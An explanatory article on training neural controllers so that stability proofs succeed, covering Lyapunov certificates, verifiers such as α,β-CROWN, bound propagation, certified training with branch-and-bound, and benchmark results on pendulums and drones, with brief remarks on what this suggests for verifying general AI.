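# Designing learned systems for verifiability: what certified neural control suggests for general AI

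## What does it mean to design a learned system for verifiability?

Designing a learned system for verifiability means choosing its training objective, architecture or outputs so that someone can later prove a stated property of it. The learned systems here are neural networks, functions with many adjustable numbers (weights) that an automatic training procedure sets from examples. No programmer writes the rules by which a network turns an input into an output, and inspecting the weights seldom reveals them. Most engineers who want assurance about a network therefore train it for performance and look for faults afterwards. Some researchers in control engineering, the discipline of steering physical systems, instead plan for the proof before they train the network. Their networks balance pendulums, steer carts and hover simulated drones, and each comes with a mathematical proof that it brings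 the physical system to its goal from every starting point in a stated region.

### Tests, proofs and verifiers

A test shows only whether the network gives the right answer on one input. Quantities such as an angle or a pixel's brightness vary continuously, so even a narrow range holds more inputs than anyone could try, and a tester has to extrapolate to the rest. In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra granted that testing is good at revealing bugs but called it "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence".

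*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) shows that strong automated attacks can miss errors known to exist. The team trained 26 small classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, to answer correctly nearly everywhere around certain chosen inputs and wrongly at one planted point near each. They then searched for the 260 planted errors with several attacks, one of which follows the network's gradients towards a mistake for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. The attacks missed 206 of them. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, the planted errors lay on average less than a thousandth of a unit from inputs that the network classified correctly. These networks are artificial, so the results don't indicate how often ordinary networks contain errors this hard to find.

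A proof covers every input in a stated set at once, including the ones nobody tried. It starts from a specification, a mathematical statement of the property to prove. Zhou and colleagues write the general form as

for every x in C, h(x) > 0,

where C is the set of inputs and h is a number, computed from the network's output, that is positive when the output is acceptable. For a classifier, C might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel, and h might be the score of the right category minus the highest score among the others. An input in C with h(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample, and one is enough to refute the specification. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) has about the smallest case possible. Take f(x) = x and the claim that the output is at least 1 whenever x lies within 0.1 of 1. The input 0.99 refutes it.

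A verifier is a program that tries to prove the specification for every input in the set. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim. It is complete if it also always reaches a correct verdict. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows a verifier three answers, "holds", "violated" and "unknown". A complete verifier never returns "unknown", and its "violated" is always right.

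Many fast verifiers give up completeness because computing the exact range of a network's outputs over C takes too long. Instead, they compute a certified bound, a limit that h provably does not cross anywhere in the region. If the lower bound on h is positive, the specification holds. If it is negative, the network may violate the specification, or the bound may be loose. In the second case, as *FAME* (2026) notes in its definitions, the verifier fails to prove something true. Loose bounds are the reason to design for verifiability. Two networks can behave equally well while a verifier proves it quickly for one and never for the other, so it helps to aim for the provable one from the start.

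A computer proof depends on the code that checks it, and that code can have bugs even when the method it implements is sound. Zhou and colleagues ran four established verifiers on their planted errors, and three returned "verified" for networks with a known counterexample. Two of those three, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, relied on a shared library that made a mistaken assumption about average-pooling layers, a component of image networks. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) also used α,β-CROWN to certify its neural controllers. Those controllers are simple feedforward networks, so this particular bug should not affect them.

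### Controllers and Lyapunov functions

A controller takes in the state of a system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, and puts out a command, such as a torque. The command changes the state, the controller takes in the new state, and the cycle repeats. Together, the controller and the system form a closed loop. Stability is a property of the whole loop, so a controller that holds one pendulum upright may drop a heavier one. A proof of stability therefore needs the system's equations as well as the neural network, and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that those equations are known.

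The natural specification for such a loop, that the system ends up at its goal, concerns an unlimited stretch of future. No verifier can run through that step by step. Control engineers get round the difficulty with a certificate, a mathematical object whose checked properties imply the specification. The best-known kind is the Lyapunov function, after Aleksandr Lyapunov, who published the theory in 1892. It assigns to each state x a number V(x) that Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, suggest thinking of as a generalized energy: a system that keeps losing it will eventually come to rest. Yang and colleagues impose three conditions, where x* is the goal state and κ a fixed positive constant:

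- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
- V(x(t+1)) − V(x(t)) ≤ −κV(x(t)) at every step.

With κ = 0.1, V must lose at least a tenth of its value at every step. V therefore shrinks towards zero, and since it is zero only at the goal, the system converges there. The verifier only has to check one step from every state, not whole trajectories, because the same condition applies again wherever that step lands.

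That argument breaks if a step lands outside the set of states the verifier examined, so every such proof specifies a region where it holds. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the goal, and a proof certifies part of it. Yang and colleagues draw a box B around the goal and let S be the states in B where V is below a threshold ρ. They require that a step from S never leave B. Since V only falls, a system that starts in S then stays in S and reaches the goal.

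### A two-dimensional example

Yang and colleagues include a case small enough to work by hand. The state is a point in the plane, x = (x₁, x₂), and the goal is the origin. The system and the controller are

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1u(t), with u(t) = −x(t).

Substituting the controller into the system gives the closed loop, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t): each step moves the point a tenth of the way home. For the Lyapunov function take the squared distance from the origin, V(x) = x₁² + x₂². It is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else. After one step,

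V(x(t+1)) = (0.9x₁)² + (0.9x₂)² = 0.81V(x(t)).

So V falls by 19% at every step, from every state, which is more than the 10% required when κ = 0.1. Let B be the box in which both coordinates run from −1 to 1. From its corner (1, 1), where V = 2, the system moves to (0.9, 0.9), where V = 1.62, below the permitted 1.8. After 22 steps, V is below 1% of its starting value. Multiplying any point in B by 0.9 keeps it in B, so the proof certifies all of B.

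Earlier methods would have certified only the largest region of the form "V below a threshold" that fits inside the box. Here that region is the disc of radius 1, which covers about 79% of the box's area. The corners would have been left without a proof, even though the controller works there too. The controller is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because the question is posed differently to the verifier.

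The example is easy because the controller is a formula that cancels. If a neural network replaces −x, this algebra no longer works. A verifier then has to bound the change in V over whole patches of the box, and whether the proof succeeds depends on how tight those bounds are.

### Auditing a network and designing one

A post hoc audit tests or verifies a network that was trained without regard to verification. It can be applied to any network as it stands, and the people who trained the network don't have to sacrifice performance. Its weakness is that when the verifier returns "unknown", an auditor can only use more computing time or a better verifier, while a designer can also change the network.

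A system can be designed for verifiability even if the proof comes after training. Yang and colleagues run their verifier once, after training, and call that step post-hoc, but they chose the network and how to train it with verification in mind.

One design choice is the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. It usually measures errors on examples. A designer can also penalize features that slow down the verifier, or use certified training, which minimizes the verifier's bound on the worst violation in a region.

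Another is the architecture, the fixed form into which training fills the numbers. Yang and colleagues build their controller as

u = φ(x) − φ(x*) + u*,

clipped to the range of permitted commands, where φ is a neural network and u* is the command that keeps the system at its goal. At x = x* the two network terms cancel and the controller outputs exactly u*, whatever the weights are. They treat the Lyapunov function the same way. In one dimension, one of their two forms reduces to V(x) = (ε + r²)(x − x*)², with r learned and ε a small positive constant. No value of r can make this negative, or zero anywhere except at the goal. Two of the three Lyapunov conditions therefore hold before training begins, and the verifier has to establish only that V falls and that the state stays in the box.

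The designer can also require the system to produce something that helps others check its answer. In the work that Dawson and colleagues survey, training produces a controller and a certificate instead of the usual controller alone. The certificate also guides training, because the pair needs correcting at any state where V fails to decrease. Dawson and colleagues write that finding a Lyapunov function by hand takes "a good deal of intuition and luck" even in the best case. Checking a proposed function requires neither, and the checker doesn't have to trust the process that found it.

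### Where the idea comes from

Programmers had this argument long before neural networks mattered. In a 1971 paper quoted in *Correct by construction* (2018), Dijkstra warned that a programmer who leaves the proof until the program is complete can expect "severe troubles". In his Turing lecture a year later, he proposed first asking what a convincing proof would look like and then writing a program to fit it. He acknowledged that this would confine programmers to programs a person can manage intellectually, but he was betting that such programs would be enough for real work. Confining AI to provable networks relies on a similar bet that those networks can do enough to be useful.

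The practice of shipping a proof with the product comes from Necula and Lee's 1996 paper *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, which described proof-carrying code. The kernel, the most privileged part of an operating system, publishes a safety policy. Anyone who wants to run a program inside the kernel must attach a formal proof that the program obeys the policy. The supplier has the hard work of finding the proof, which the kernel can then easily check. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* describes the same arrangement for host systems in general.

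By the 2010s researchers were asking for something similar in AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pointed to seL4, a complete operating-system kernel with a mathematical check against a formal specification, and argued that it should be possible to verify the designs of AI systems too, especially if guarantees about separate components combine into guarantees about the whole. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, set out what this would take. A verifier needs three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. All three are hard to supply for systems that learn, and the authors proposed five principles in response:

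1. Gather data actively to model the environment, and have the system identify and monitor the assumptions it relies on.
2. Specify the behaviour of the whole system, and not of the learned part alone.
3. Build simplified models of learned components, and have those components explain their predictions.
4. Develop randomized and quantitative methods for generating data, testing and verification.
5. Construct systems from their specifications, combining checks at design time with checks during operation.

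The last comes closest to design for verifiability. A car is a good example of the second. An engineer can write down "keep a minimum distance from every object" as a specification for the car, even though nobody has a formal definition of a pedestrian against which to verify its vision network.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) brought the idea into neural network training in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, where they called it "co-design". They observed that researchers typically treat training and verification as separate steps, and instead trained image classifiers to be both robust and quick to verify.

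Control engineers can supply all three of the inputs that Seshia and colleagues ask for: equations for a pendulum, a goal that fits in one line and a network of modest size. For a car in rush-hour traffic, Seshia and colleagues doubted that anyone could list all the variables that matter. They thought a formal specification was perhaps impossible for a task resembling the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation. General-purpose AI systems routinely do work of that sort, yet advocates of guaranteed-safe AI, a family of proposals for systems that carry quantitative safety guarantees, want proofs for them too. Success in control supports that ambition if the proofs succeeded because of how researchers designed the networks, since others can copy a design method. The support is much weaker if the proofs succeeded because pendulums and simulated drones have known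 equations, obvious goals and few dimensions.

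## How are neural controllers trained so that a proof succeeds?

Researchers prepare for the proof at every stage of training, from the formulas they start with to the data they give the verifier at the end. The networks are tiny by current standards. Shi and colleagues' controllers have eight units in each hidden layer, and the deepest has four layers. A verifier can still spend hours on a network of that size, or fail altogether, and most of the method is meant to prevent this.

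### What holds by construction

The formulas of Yang and colleagues already guarantee the right command at the goal and a Lyapunov function that is positive everywhere else. Their quadratic version of that function is a plain bowl with elliptical level curves, though, and the states from which a controller succeeds may form a less regular shape. Their second form therefore includes a neural network φ:

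V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

Here R is a learned matrix, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive constant and ‖·‖₁ sums the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first term can't be negative, and the second is zero only at the goal because εI + RᵀR never turns a nonzero vector into zero.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, get more out of the architecture. With the goal at the origin, they define V(x) as half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), where G is a network whose layers limit how much it can stretch or compress distances. If G multiplies every distance by at least μ and at most ν, then

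(μ²/2)‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ (ν²/2)‖x‖²,

so V always lies between two bowls of known steepness. The squares have a price. They give the team's solver a quadratic quantity to maximize where it would otherwise have a linear one, which generally takes longer. For another of their architectures the team offers a version with absolute values in place of squares, which keeps the problem linear.

The same method works for controllers that must estimate the state from sensor readings. Yang and colleagues train a second network, called an observer, to make the estimate, and they write its formula so that an exactly correct estimate at one step stays correct at the next.

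### The condition left to verify

No such formula makes V fall along the system's path, since that depends on the whole closed loop. Writing x′ for the state one step after x, Shi and colleagues require for every x in the box B:

if V(x) < ρ, then V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ lies in B.

The newer condition applies only to states where V is less than ρ. Earlier methods required V to fall throughout the box, including at states that the final certificate would not cover. When Yang and colleagues tried that older requirement on a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane, their search could always find counterexamples during training.

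To train on this condition, the researchers turn it into a single number, the violation function:

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + d(x′)}

where d(x′) adds up how far each coordinate of x′ overshoots the box. The condition holds at x exactly when g(x) is zero or negative.

In the two-dimensional example from the previous section, a weaker controller, u = −0.2x, would multiply the state by 0.98 at each step instead of 0.9. From the corner (1, 1), V would then fall from 2 to about 1.92, but κ = 0.1 requires it to fall to 1.8 or less. If ρ = 3, g = min{1, 0.12} = 0.12, and the positive value means the condition is violated. If ρ = 1, the corner is outside the certified region, so the condition doesn't apply there and g = −1. The controller still violates the condition at (0.5, 0.5), inside the region, because V is 0.5 and g is about 0.03.

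Training can remove a violation at a state x by improving the controller or by raising V(x) above ρ, which drops x from the certified region. The second way is often easier, and researchers have to guard against it.

### Training on counterexamples

Ordinary training on random states is a poor fit for this problem, since a proof tolerates no exceptions and random states may miss the few that fail. Counterexample-guided training looks for those few. In the version of Yang and colleagues, it repeats three steps:

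1. Set the threshold ρ. The program samples points on the surface of the box, slides them along it towards lower values of V, and sets ρ to a multiple of the lowest value it finds.
2. Search for counterexamples. Starting from random states in the box, the program follows the gradient of the violation uphill and moves any state that leaves the box back to its edge. This is projected gradient descent, the standard way to attack image classifiers.
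3. Add the resulting states to the training set, and adjust the weights of the controller and the Lyapunov function to reduce the violation over the whole set.

The team starts with a small box and enlarges it as training proceeds.

Many earlier methods found their counterexamples with exact solvers, which are slow. Yang and colleagues report that a faster gradient search is enough to guide training, so the slower proof can wait until the end. Other groups still combine gradient search with exact solvers. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a training set that grows with states from gradient search and two other heuristics, and with counterexamples from a solver that checks the condition formally. Ledesma Martin and Pauli likewise add their verifier's counterexamples to the training set and repeat the process until the proof succeeds.

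The controller first learns to imitate a linear quadratic regulator, a standard linear controller that engineers compute from a simplified version of the physics near the goal. The Lyapunov function is then fitted to that controller, and finally the two are trained together. Training can't start from random weights because a random controller may make the system unstable, and joint training then often fails to converge.

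When the search stops finding violations, the controller probably behaves well, but Shi and colleagues object that this does little to help the proof. A verifier has to bound g over whole regions, and a loss computed at single states doesn't account for how loose those bounds are. Yang and colleagues address this indirectly by penalizing large weights, which discourages outputs that change sharply with the input. This makes verification easier, but the penalty doesn't measure how difficult a controller is to verify.

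### Two networks that compute the same function

A proof about a network can fail even if the network behaves well. For example, suppose two small networks each need a proof that their output stays between −1 and 1 for inputs in the same range. The first computes 0.5x directly. The second computes 2.5x and 2x in two hidden units and subtracts the second from the first. Both networks give the same output for every input, so no test of their outputs could distinguish them.

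Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a certified bound. It replaces each number in the calculation with a range and passes the ranges forward through the network. For the first network it gives −0.5 to 0.5, which completes the proof. For the second, one hidden unit ranges from −2.5 to 2.5 and the other from −2 to 2, so the upper bound on their difference is 2.5 − (−2) = 4.5. The output could reach that bound only if x were 1 in one unit and −1 in the other, which is impossible. The bound is too loose because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a variable as a separate variable. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) call this the dependency problem in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*.

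Cutting the range into pieces helps. On a piece of width w that ends at x = 1, the upper bound is

2.5 × 1 − 2(1 − w) = 0.5 + 2w,

which is at most 1 when w is at most 0.25. No other piece of that width gives a larger bound in either direction. The second network therefore needs eight equal pieces where the first needs one.

Eight calculations take little computing time, but the count grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The planar drone has six state variables: two for position, one for angle, and a speed for each of those three. Cutting every axis of a six-dimensional box into eight gives 8⁶ = 262,144 boxes. With eight variables, there would be almost 17 million.

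Harapanahalli and colleagues met the same problem when trying to prove contraction, which requires neighbouring paths of a system to draw together. Proving this means showing that a certain quantity never exceeds zero. They wrote the quantity in two algebraically equal ways and applied interval arithmetic to both over the same ranges. One form gave bounds of −5.75 and 1.5, which are inconclusive, while the other gave −5 and 0, which prove the condition.

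### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation is a better method that makes the two networks equally easy to verify. It carries expressions in x through the calculation and substitutes the range of x only at the end. Working backwards from the second network's output, it simplifies 2.5x − 2x to 0.5x, so one box is enough again.

The looseness comes back with nonlinear units, which every useful network needs. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph has a kink at zero, so no single straight line matches it on a range that includes both negative and positive numbers. In the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain how α,β-CROWN encloses the graph between two straight lines. On the range from −1 to 1, the upper line is 0.5x + 0.5 and the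 lower line is αx, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Now put a ReLU into each hidden unit of the second network, so that it computes 2.5·ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x). To bound the output from above, the verifier has to use the upper line for the unit it adds and the lower line for the unit it subtracts:

2.5(0.5x + 0.5) − 2αx = 1.25 + (1.25 − 2α)x

The best choice is α = 0.625, which removes x and leaves an upper bound of 1.25. The true maximum is 0.5, so this bound is too loose to prove that the output stays below 1. The same method gives exactly 0.5 for the equivalent single-unit network, 0.5·ReLU(x).

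In a control problem, the verifier has to bound a violation function that contains the controller, the physics and the Lyapunov function, evaluated both before and after the step. The physics may include sines and products, which need their own enclosing lines, and each of these can add slack. Designers can simplify the physics too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a shallow ReLU network, trained to approximate the planar drone's dynamics, replaces its equations, so the verifier has only one kind of nonlinearity to handle. The proof then covers the approximation, and it applies to the original equations only if someone bounds the difference between the two.

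### Branch-and-bound

Linear bounds are tighter on smaller input regions. In the ReLU example, splitting the region at x = 0 makes the bounds exact, because both units output 0 on the left and x on the right. Branch-and-bound splits regions this way wherever the bounds are too loose.

According to Li and colleagues, α,β-CROWN first runs a quick gradient search for a counterexample, which would end the verification if found. It then computes bounds over the whole box. If those are inconclusive, it splits the box in two and computes bounds for each half, discarding the parts it can settle and splitting the rest again. For the Lyapunov condition, a part is settled once the bounds show that V is at least ρ throughout it, or that V falls by the required fraction and the next state stays in B. A graphics processor can work on tens of thousands of parts at once. The verifier stops when no parts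 remain, or when it runs out of time and returns "unknown".

Where a box is cut considerably affects how much computation the proof takes. The simplest rule is to halve the longest side. Another rule multiplies each side's length by the size of the corresponding variable's coefficient in the linear bound, and halves the side with the largest product, because the bound varies most along that side.

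The area around the goal is difficult to verify under any splitting rule because V and the required fall in V both approach zero there, so even slightly loose bounds prevent a proof. Yang and colleagues changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the goal itself. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the goal out of the verification. They acknowledge that the result can give a practical guarantee of stability under further conditions, but doesn't establish that the system converges exactly to the goal.

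Some researchers choose networks for which splitting a region tightens the verifier's bounds more. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) uses networks with known limits on how quickly their outputs can change as their inputs change. Its branch-and-bound scheme uses those limits to compute bounds, because interval methods often give bounds too loose to be useful on large regions.

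### Certified training with branch-and-bound

Shi and colleagues put the verifier's bound into the training loss, a method they call CT-BaB (certified training with branch-and-bound). This is possible because linear bound propagation consists of differentiable operations, so training software can compute how a small change in each weight would move the bound, just as it does for an ordinary error.

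The effect is easiest to see in the earlier network without ReLUs, which computes ax − bx. Suppose training starts at a = 2.5 and b = 2, and interval arithmetic provides the bound. A loss that measures violations at sampled inputs is already zero because the output never exceeds 0.5, so training with it changes nothing. The certified bound is a + b = 4.5, above the limit of 1, so a loss based on this bound reduces both weights at the same rate. At a = 0.75 and b = 0.25, the bound reaches 1 and the loss reaches zero. The network still computes 0.5x, but the proof now needs one box instead of eight.

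In a real controller the weights affect behaviour and bounds together, so training has to balance the two. The loss in CT-BaB is an average over boxes D that together cover B, plus a further term for the size of the certified region:

L = average of [max(0, ḡ(D) + ε) + λ·max(0, g(x_D) + ε)] + region term

Here ḡ(D) is the certified upper bound on the violation anywhere in D, and x_D is the worst state that a short gradient search finds there. Setting ε to 0.0001 adds a small margin, and λ, which has the same value, gives the second part a small weight. That part is a small-scale form of counterexample-guided training. It helps remove most of the real violations early, which leaves the certified part to reduce the looseness of the bound.

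Earlier work on certified training mostly concerned small neighbourhoods around individual inputs, such as slight changes to one photograph. A Lyapunov proof has to cover all of B, and a single bound over a region that large is too loose to train on. Cutting B finely and evenly from the start would waste most of the effort on easy areas. Shi and colleagues therefore split the boxes during training:

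1. Lay a coarse grid over B, with about as many boxes as the program processes in one batch of 30,000.
2. Train on these boxes for 100 steps.
3. From then on, after each pass through the boxes, halve every box whose certified bound is still above zero. For each one, the program tries every axis and chooses the cut that gives the two halves the lowest combined loss.
4. Replace the old box with its halves and continue training.

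The program splits the boxes in difficult areas into many small ones and leaves those in easy areas whole. For the planar drone with six state variables, the number of boxes grew from 46,336 to about 29 million. A box that has passed can also fail after a later change in the weights, and the program then splits it again.

Harapanahalli and colleagues also train on certified bounds, in their case for contraction. They say that this lets them optimize directly against the overestimation.

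### Keeping the certified region from shrinking away

The loss so far has a trivial solution in which V exceeds ρ almost everywhere. The condition then barely constrains the controller, and g is negative across nearly the whole box. The verifier would correctly accept the result, since the specification holds. But the certificate would cover only a tiny region around the goal, and the controller might be useless anywhere else.

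Shi and colleagues prevent this with the region term. At each step the program draws random states from B and counts how many have V below ρ. If the share falls short of a target, it adds a penalty for each sampled state:

max(0, V(x) − ρ + ε)

The penalty lowers V at states outside the region, which brings more of them inside. Once the share of states inside the region reaches the target, the penalty switches off. (The formula printed in the paper has the signs of ρ and ε reversed, which would penalize every sample, but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.) Because ρ is fixed at 1, training can enlarge the region only by changing V.

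The target is the only setting tuned for each system, and it is set as high as training allows. It is between 60% and 90% of the box for the pendulum and the path-following vehicle, and 10% for the other systems. A higher target makes training harder because the controller must provably succeed from more difficult starting points.

Yang and colleagues instead pick states that they want the region to include and penalize the ratio V(x)/ρ wherever it exceeds 1. They choose these states using a Lyapunov function from a classical linear controller, so that the region grows evenly in all directions. Unlike the random sampling of Shi and colleagues, this method uses an existing solution as a guide.

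Both terms express the requirement that the certified region be large. The Lyapunov condition leaves this out, since it only requires the controller to work inside the region. In control, the requirement is easy to add because anyone can count the states a region contains.

### Handing the boxes to the verifier

The guarantee comes from a separate run of α,β-CROWN after training. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, up to 6% of the boxes still have a certified bound above zero when training ends, and α,β-CROWN has to verify every one of them.

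By default, the verifier would start from the whole of B and would probably split it differently from the training program. Shi and colleagues modified the verifier to load the final training boxes instead. It can then confirm most of them immediately and split only the rest, which considerably shortens the proof. The verifier still computes its own bounds for each box, so the only requirement on the training boxes is that they cover all of B.

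Yang and colleagues pass on an estimate of ρ instead of boxes. Their program uses the verifier to check whether the condition holds at that value. It then raises or lowers ρ until it has one value that passes and one that fails, and repeatedly halves the gap between them. The result is close to the largest region the verifier can certify for the finished controller.

If the final run fails, the designers can resume training to lower the certified bounds further, which may make the next run succeed. Shi and colleagues warn that this won't always work, and that a system with too many dimensions may remain impossible to verify no matter how long training lasts.

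## What do the results in neural control show?

Shi and colleagues tested certified training by repeating the experiments of Yang and colleagues with CT-BaB in place of counterexample-guided training. They kept the same network sizes and verifier, α,β-CROWN. For each finished controller, they recorded how long the proof took and how large a region it covered. They estimated the region's volume by laying a grid over the box and counting the points inside the region.

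The simplest systems are a pendulum that has to swing upright and a vehicle that has to follow a curved path, each with a strong and a weak limit on the controller's commands. The hardest is the planar drone. The pendulum and the drone also have versions where the controller can't read the full state. The pendulum's controller then receives only the angle, and the drone's receives a few distances from a simulated lidar, a laser range sensor. An observer network estimates the rest of the state, and the proof has to cover its errors as additional variables. The lidar drone has eight variables: height, tilt, the speed of each, and an estimation error for each of those four.

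| System | Variables | Proof time, Yang and colleagues | Proof time, Shi and colleagues | The same, with training boxes loaded | Growth in certified volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 2.1× |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 2.4× |
| Vehicle, strong steering | 2 | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 1.1× |
| Vehicle, weak steering | 2 | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 1.3× |
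| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 2.0× |
| Drone, full state | 6 | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 16× |
| Drone, lidar | 8 | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 164× |

With the training boxes loaded, CT-BaB gave a faster proof and a larger region on every system. For the drone with full state, the new network alone cut the proof time from 1.1 hours to 144 seconds, and loading the boxes cut it to 49 seconds. For the drone with lidar, the verifier timed out on the new network after 12 hours and succeeded only with the boxes loaded. Shi and colleagues consider the timeout reasonable because the region is 164 times larger. Still, the result on this hardest system gives no evidence that the network is easy to verify by itself, since the proof also needed the boxes produced during training.

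Five of the seven baseline proof times, including both drone times, come from results Yang and colleagues published in 2024, so faster hardware or a newer version of the verifier may account for part of the difference on those systems.

Longer training offsets some of the time CT-BaB saves on the proof. CT-BaB took 1.5 hours to train the full-state drone's controller, while the older method took 8.1 minutes. Training and proof together took 1.51 hours, compared with 1.24 for the older method, so CT-BaB was slower overall, though it certified far more. On the lidar drone it was faster, at 2.8 hours compared with 9.

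### Designed controllers and controllers that merely work

Yang and colleagues also trained each controller jointly with its certificate, rather than auditing it afterward. The table therefore measures what further design for verifiability adds to a method that already includes a good deal of it.

A better verifier can also speed up verification without any change to the network. Yang and colleagues took controllers that Wu and colleagues had trained in 2023 and verified them with α,β-CROWN instead of the original mixed-integer solver. Verification time for a cart balancing a pole fell from 448 seconds to 129. For the pendulum, it rose from 7.8 seconds to 11.3, most of which was startup time.

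*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing a controller trained to be verifiable with one that only works. The first stage of training produces a rough Lyapunov function and a controller that reaches the goal from almost everywhere in its estimated region. The second stage is counterexample-guided training. When training stopped after the first stage, all the controllers for the cart-pole and the full-state drone passed a test on randomly sampled trajectories, but none passed a gradient search for violations, let alone formal verification. With the second stage added, every cart-pole controller passed formal verification.

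The gradient search had found real violations, so a tighter verifier could not have proved those certificates valid. The experiment doesn't rule out that an auditor could have found a different Lyapunov function for the same controller, but it shows that a controller can pass every sampled test while the certificate trained with it is false.

*Training with Hard Constraints*, by Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), studies the training of the certificate on its own. Random disturbances constantly affect their systems, so the specification is probabilistic. The system should reach its goal without first entering an unsafe region at least 95% of the time. The certificate is again an energy-like function V. It is never negative, is at most 1 at the starting states and at least 20 in the unsafe region, and falls on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe region. The chance that V climbs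 from 1 to 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, which gives the required 95%.

The team trained V on certified bounds and compared it with a 2025 method by Neustroev and colleagues, which trains V at sampled states and checks it afterwards. On a two-variable pendulum with a fixed controller, the older method was faster, taking 129 seconds against 423, although it divided the region into more than five times as many cells. On a three-variable system, the older method ran out of memory at 434,186 cells, while the certificate trained on bounds needed 7,319. This is fairly direct evidence for designing the certificate with the proof in mind, at least for systems with more variables.

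### Repeated runs

A single trained network may succeed because of a lucky random start, so Li and colleagues ran the two older methods five times each on most of the same systems. On the full-state drone, CT-BaB still had the advantage shown in that row of the table, certifying an average volume of 44.5 against 2.3 for counterexample-guided training. CT-BaB succeeded in four of its five runs, while counterexample-guided training succeeded in all five.

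Other results are less secure. On the cart-pole, CT-BaB succeeded in only one run of five. On the path-following vehicle, the older method certified the larger region on average under both steering limits (24.1 against 15.3, and 14.9 against 12.5). The rerun is also not an independent replication, since Huan Zhang is an author of all three papers. The evidence supports a large gain on the drone, but the gain on small systems, where proofs were already quick, is uncertain.

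### How the effort grows

Shi and colleagues also report how many boxes there were at the end of training and how many subproblems the verifier then checked. The last column of this table gives the certified volume divided by the volume of the box.

| System | Variables | Boxes after training | Verifier subproblems | Share of box certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 68,686 | 12 | 88% |
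| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | 2.3 million | 14,196 | 79% |
| Vehicle, strong steering | 2 | 596,100 | 60,079 | 58% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 3.8 million | 17,940 | 8% |
| PVTOL aircraft | 6 | 19.0 million | 40.6 million | 0.9% |
| Drone, full state | 6 | 29.0 million | 154 million | 1.0% |
| Drone, lidar | 8 | 20.4 million | 2.7 billion | 0.1% |

(PVTOL stands for planar vertical take-off and landing. It is a simplified aircraft that moves in a vertical plane.)

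The pendulum had only 12 subproblems because training had settled more than 99.99% of its boxes. For the lidar drone, about 1.2 million boxes were still unsettled when training ended, and the verifier examined more than 2,000 subproblems for each.

Dimension doesn't explain all of this growth. Weakening the pendulum's motor raises the count from 12 to 14,196 with the same two variables, and the four-variable cart-pole needs fewer subproblems than the two-variable vehicle. Kong and colleagues showed the effect of dimension more cleanly by adding variables to a simple noisy system without changing its form. As they went from two variables to five, one at a time, the number of cells rose from 607 to 7,319, 61,228 and then 342,208, and the running time rose from 14 seconds to 11 minutes, 71 minutes and then 32 hours.

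They put the method's practical limit at around five variables. When they trained the controller as well as the certificate, their largest examples had three variables. One of these, a model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, which has to pass safely from near-hover to forward flight, took almost 23 hours.

### How much of the box the proofs cover

For the full-state drone, Shi and colleagues use a box with sides of 1.5, 1.5, 2π, 8, 8 and 6, and a volume of about 5,429. The certified region has a volume of 54.39, or 1.0% of the box. The share would be 2% of the box listed by Yang and colleagues, which has half that range of tilt. For the lidar drone, the certified region has a volume of 0.0000011 in a box of 0.000997, or 0.11%. The region term in the training loss set a target of 10% in both cases, so both results fell well short.

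These percentages understate the results because ellipsoids fill high-dimensional boxes poorly. The Lyapunov function for both drones has the quadratic form, so each certified region is an ellipsoid, cut off wherever it extends outside the box. The largest ellipsoid that fits inside a six-dimensional box occupies only 8.1% of the volume, and in eight dimensions the figure is 1.6%. In both cases, shrinking that ellipsoid to about 70% of its width in every direction reduces it to the certified volume.

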